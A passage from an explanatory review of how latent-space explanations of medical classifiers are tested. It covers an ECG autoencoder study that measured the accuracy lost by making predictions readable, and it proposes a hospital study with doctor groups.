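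Cohen and colleagues also compared the heat maps with outlines drawn by experts. Autoencoders with longer codes produced heat maps that overlapped more with the outlines, but their videos looked worse, with spotty changes that seemed unrelated to the disease. Choosing an autoencoder by its overlap score would therefore have given the readers a worse explanation.

### The accuracy cost of readable heartbeats

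In cardiology, researchers have used VAEs to describe the electrical trace of a heartbeat with a few factors, such as the height of a wave or the gap between two waves. If a simple model predicts from these factors, a doctor can see which features of the trace raised or lowered the prediction. This approach is closer to GdVAE than to CLUE because the VAE is part of the predictor.

Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, measured how much accuracy is lost by making a model explainable. They trained VAEs on about 1.2 million electrocardiograms and used the resulting factors to predict age, sex and death within five years. They did this with a linear model, which gives each factor a fixed weight, and with a small neural network, which can combine factors in ways that are hard to interpret.

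| VAE | Informative factors | Age error, linear / network | Sex, linear / network | Mortality, linear / network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low capacity | 18 | 10.9 / 9.7 years | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.79 |
| Full capacity | 51 | 10.1 / 8.5 years | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.77 / 0.81 |

Each score for sex and mortality is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Reducing the number of factors from 51 to 18 and replacing the network with the linear model both improve readability, but each change lowers every score. The low-capacity VAE also failed to reproduce some wave peaks accurately, so a doctor who prefers 18 factors to 51 gets a less accurate picture of the heartbeat.

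The changes that the VAE associated with age, sex and mortality matched what cardiologists already know. With age, for example, the waves became wider and some became flatter. This makes the factors plausible. But Patlatzoglou and colleagues' scores measure how well the model predicts, and a doctor could find every factor familiar and still miss a wrong prediction.

### Choosing a test

Synthetic data lets researchers check whether a changed input was really repaired or only fooled the classifier, but only for the kinds of data that the source can generate. Benchmarks are easy to run and good at exposing outright failures, such as CLUE's on the nine datasets, but their scores don't measure whether anyone learns something from the explanation. A prediction task like the student survey measures that directly. However, a person may predict a classifier's behaviour perfectly and still not know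 when it is wrong. Testing for that requires a study in which the classifier's errors are known, like the one with the radiologists.

The altered MNIST study suggests a way to combine these strengths. A hospital could remove one kind of case from the training data, so that it knows where the classifier is weak, and then ask doctors to find the weakness. One group would see the latent-space explanations, another heat maps, and a third only the predictions. The third group is essential because the latent-space explanations could outperform heat maps without helping doctors, if the heat maps made them worse at finding the weakness.
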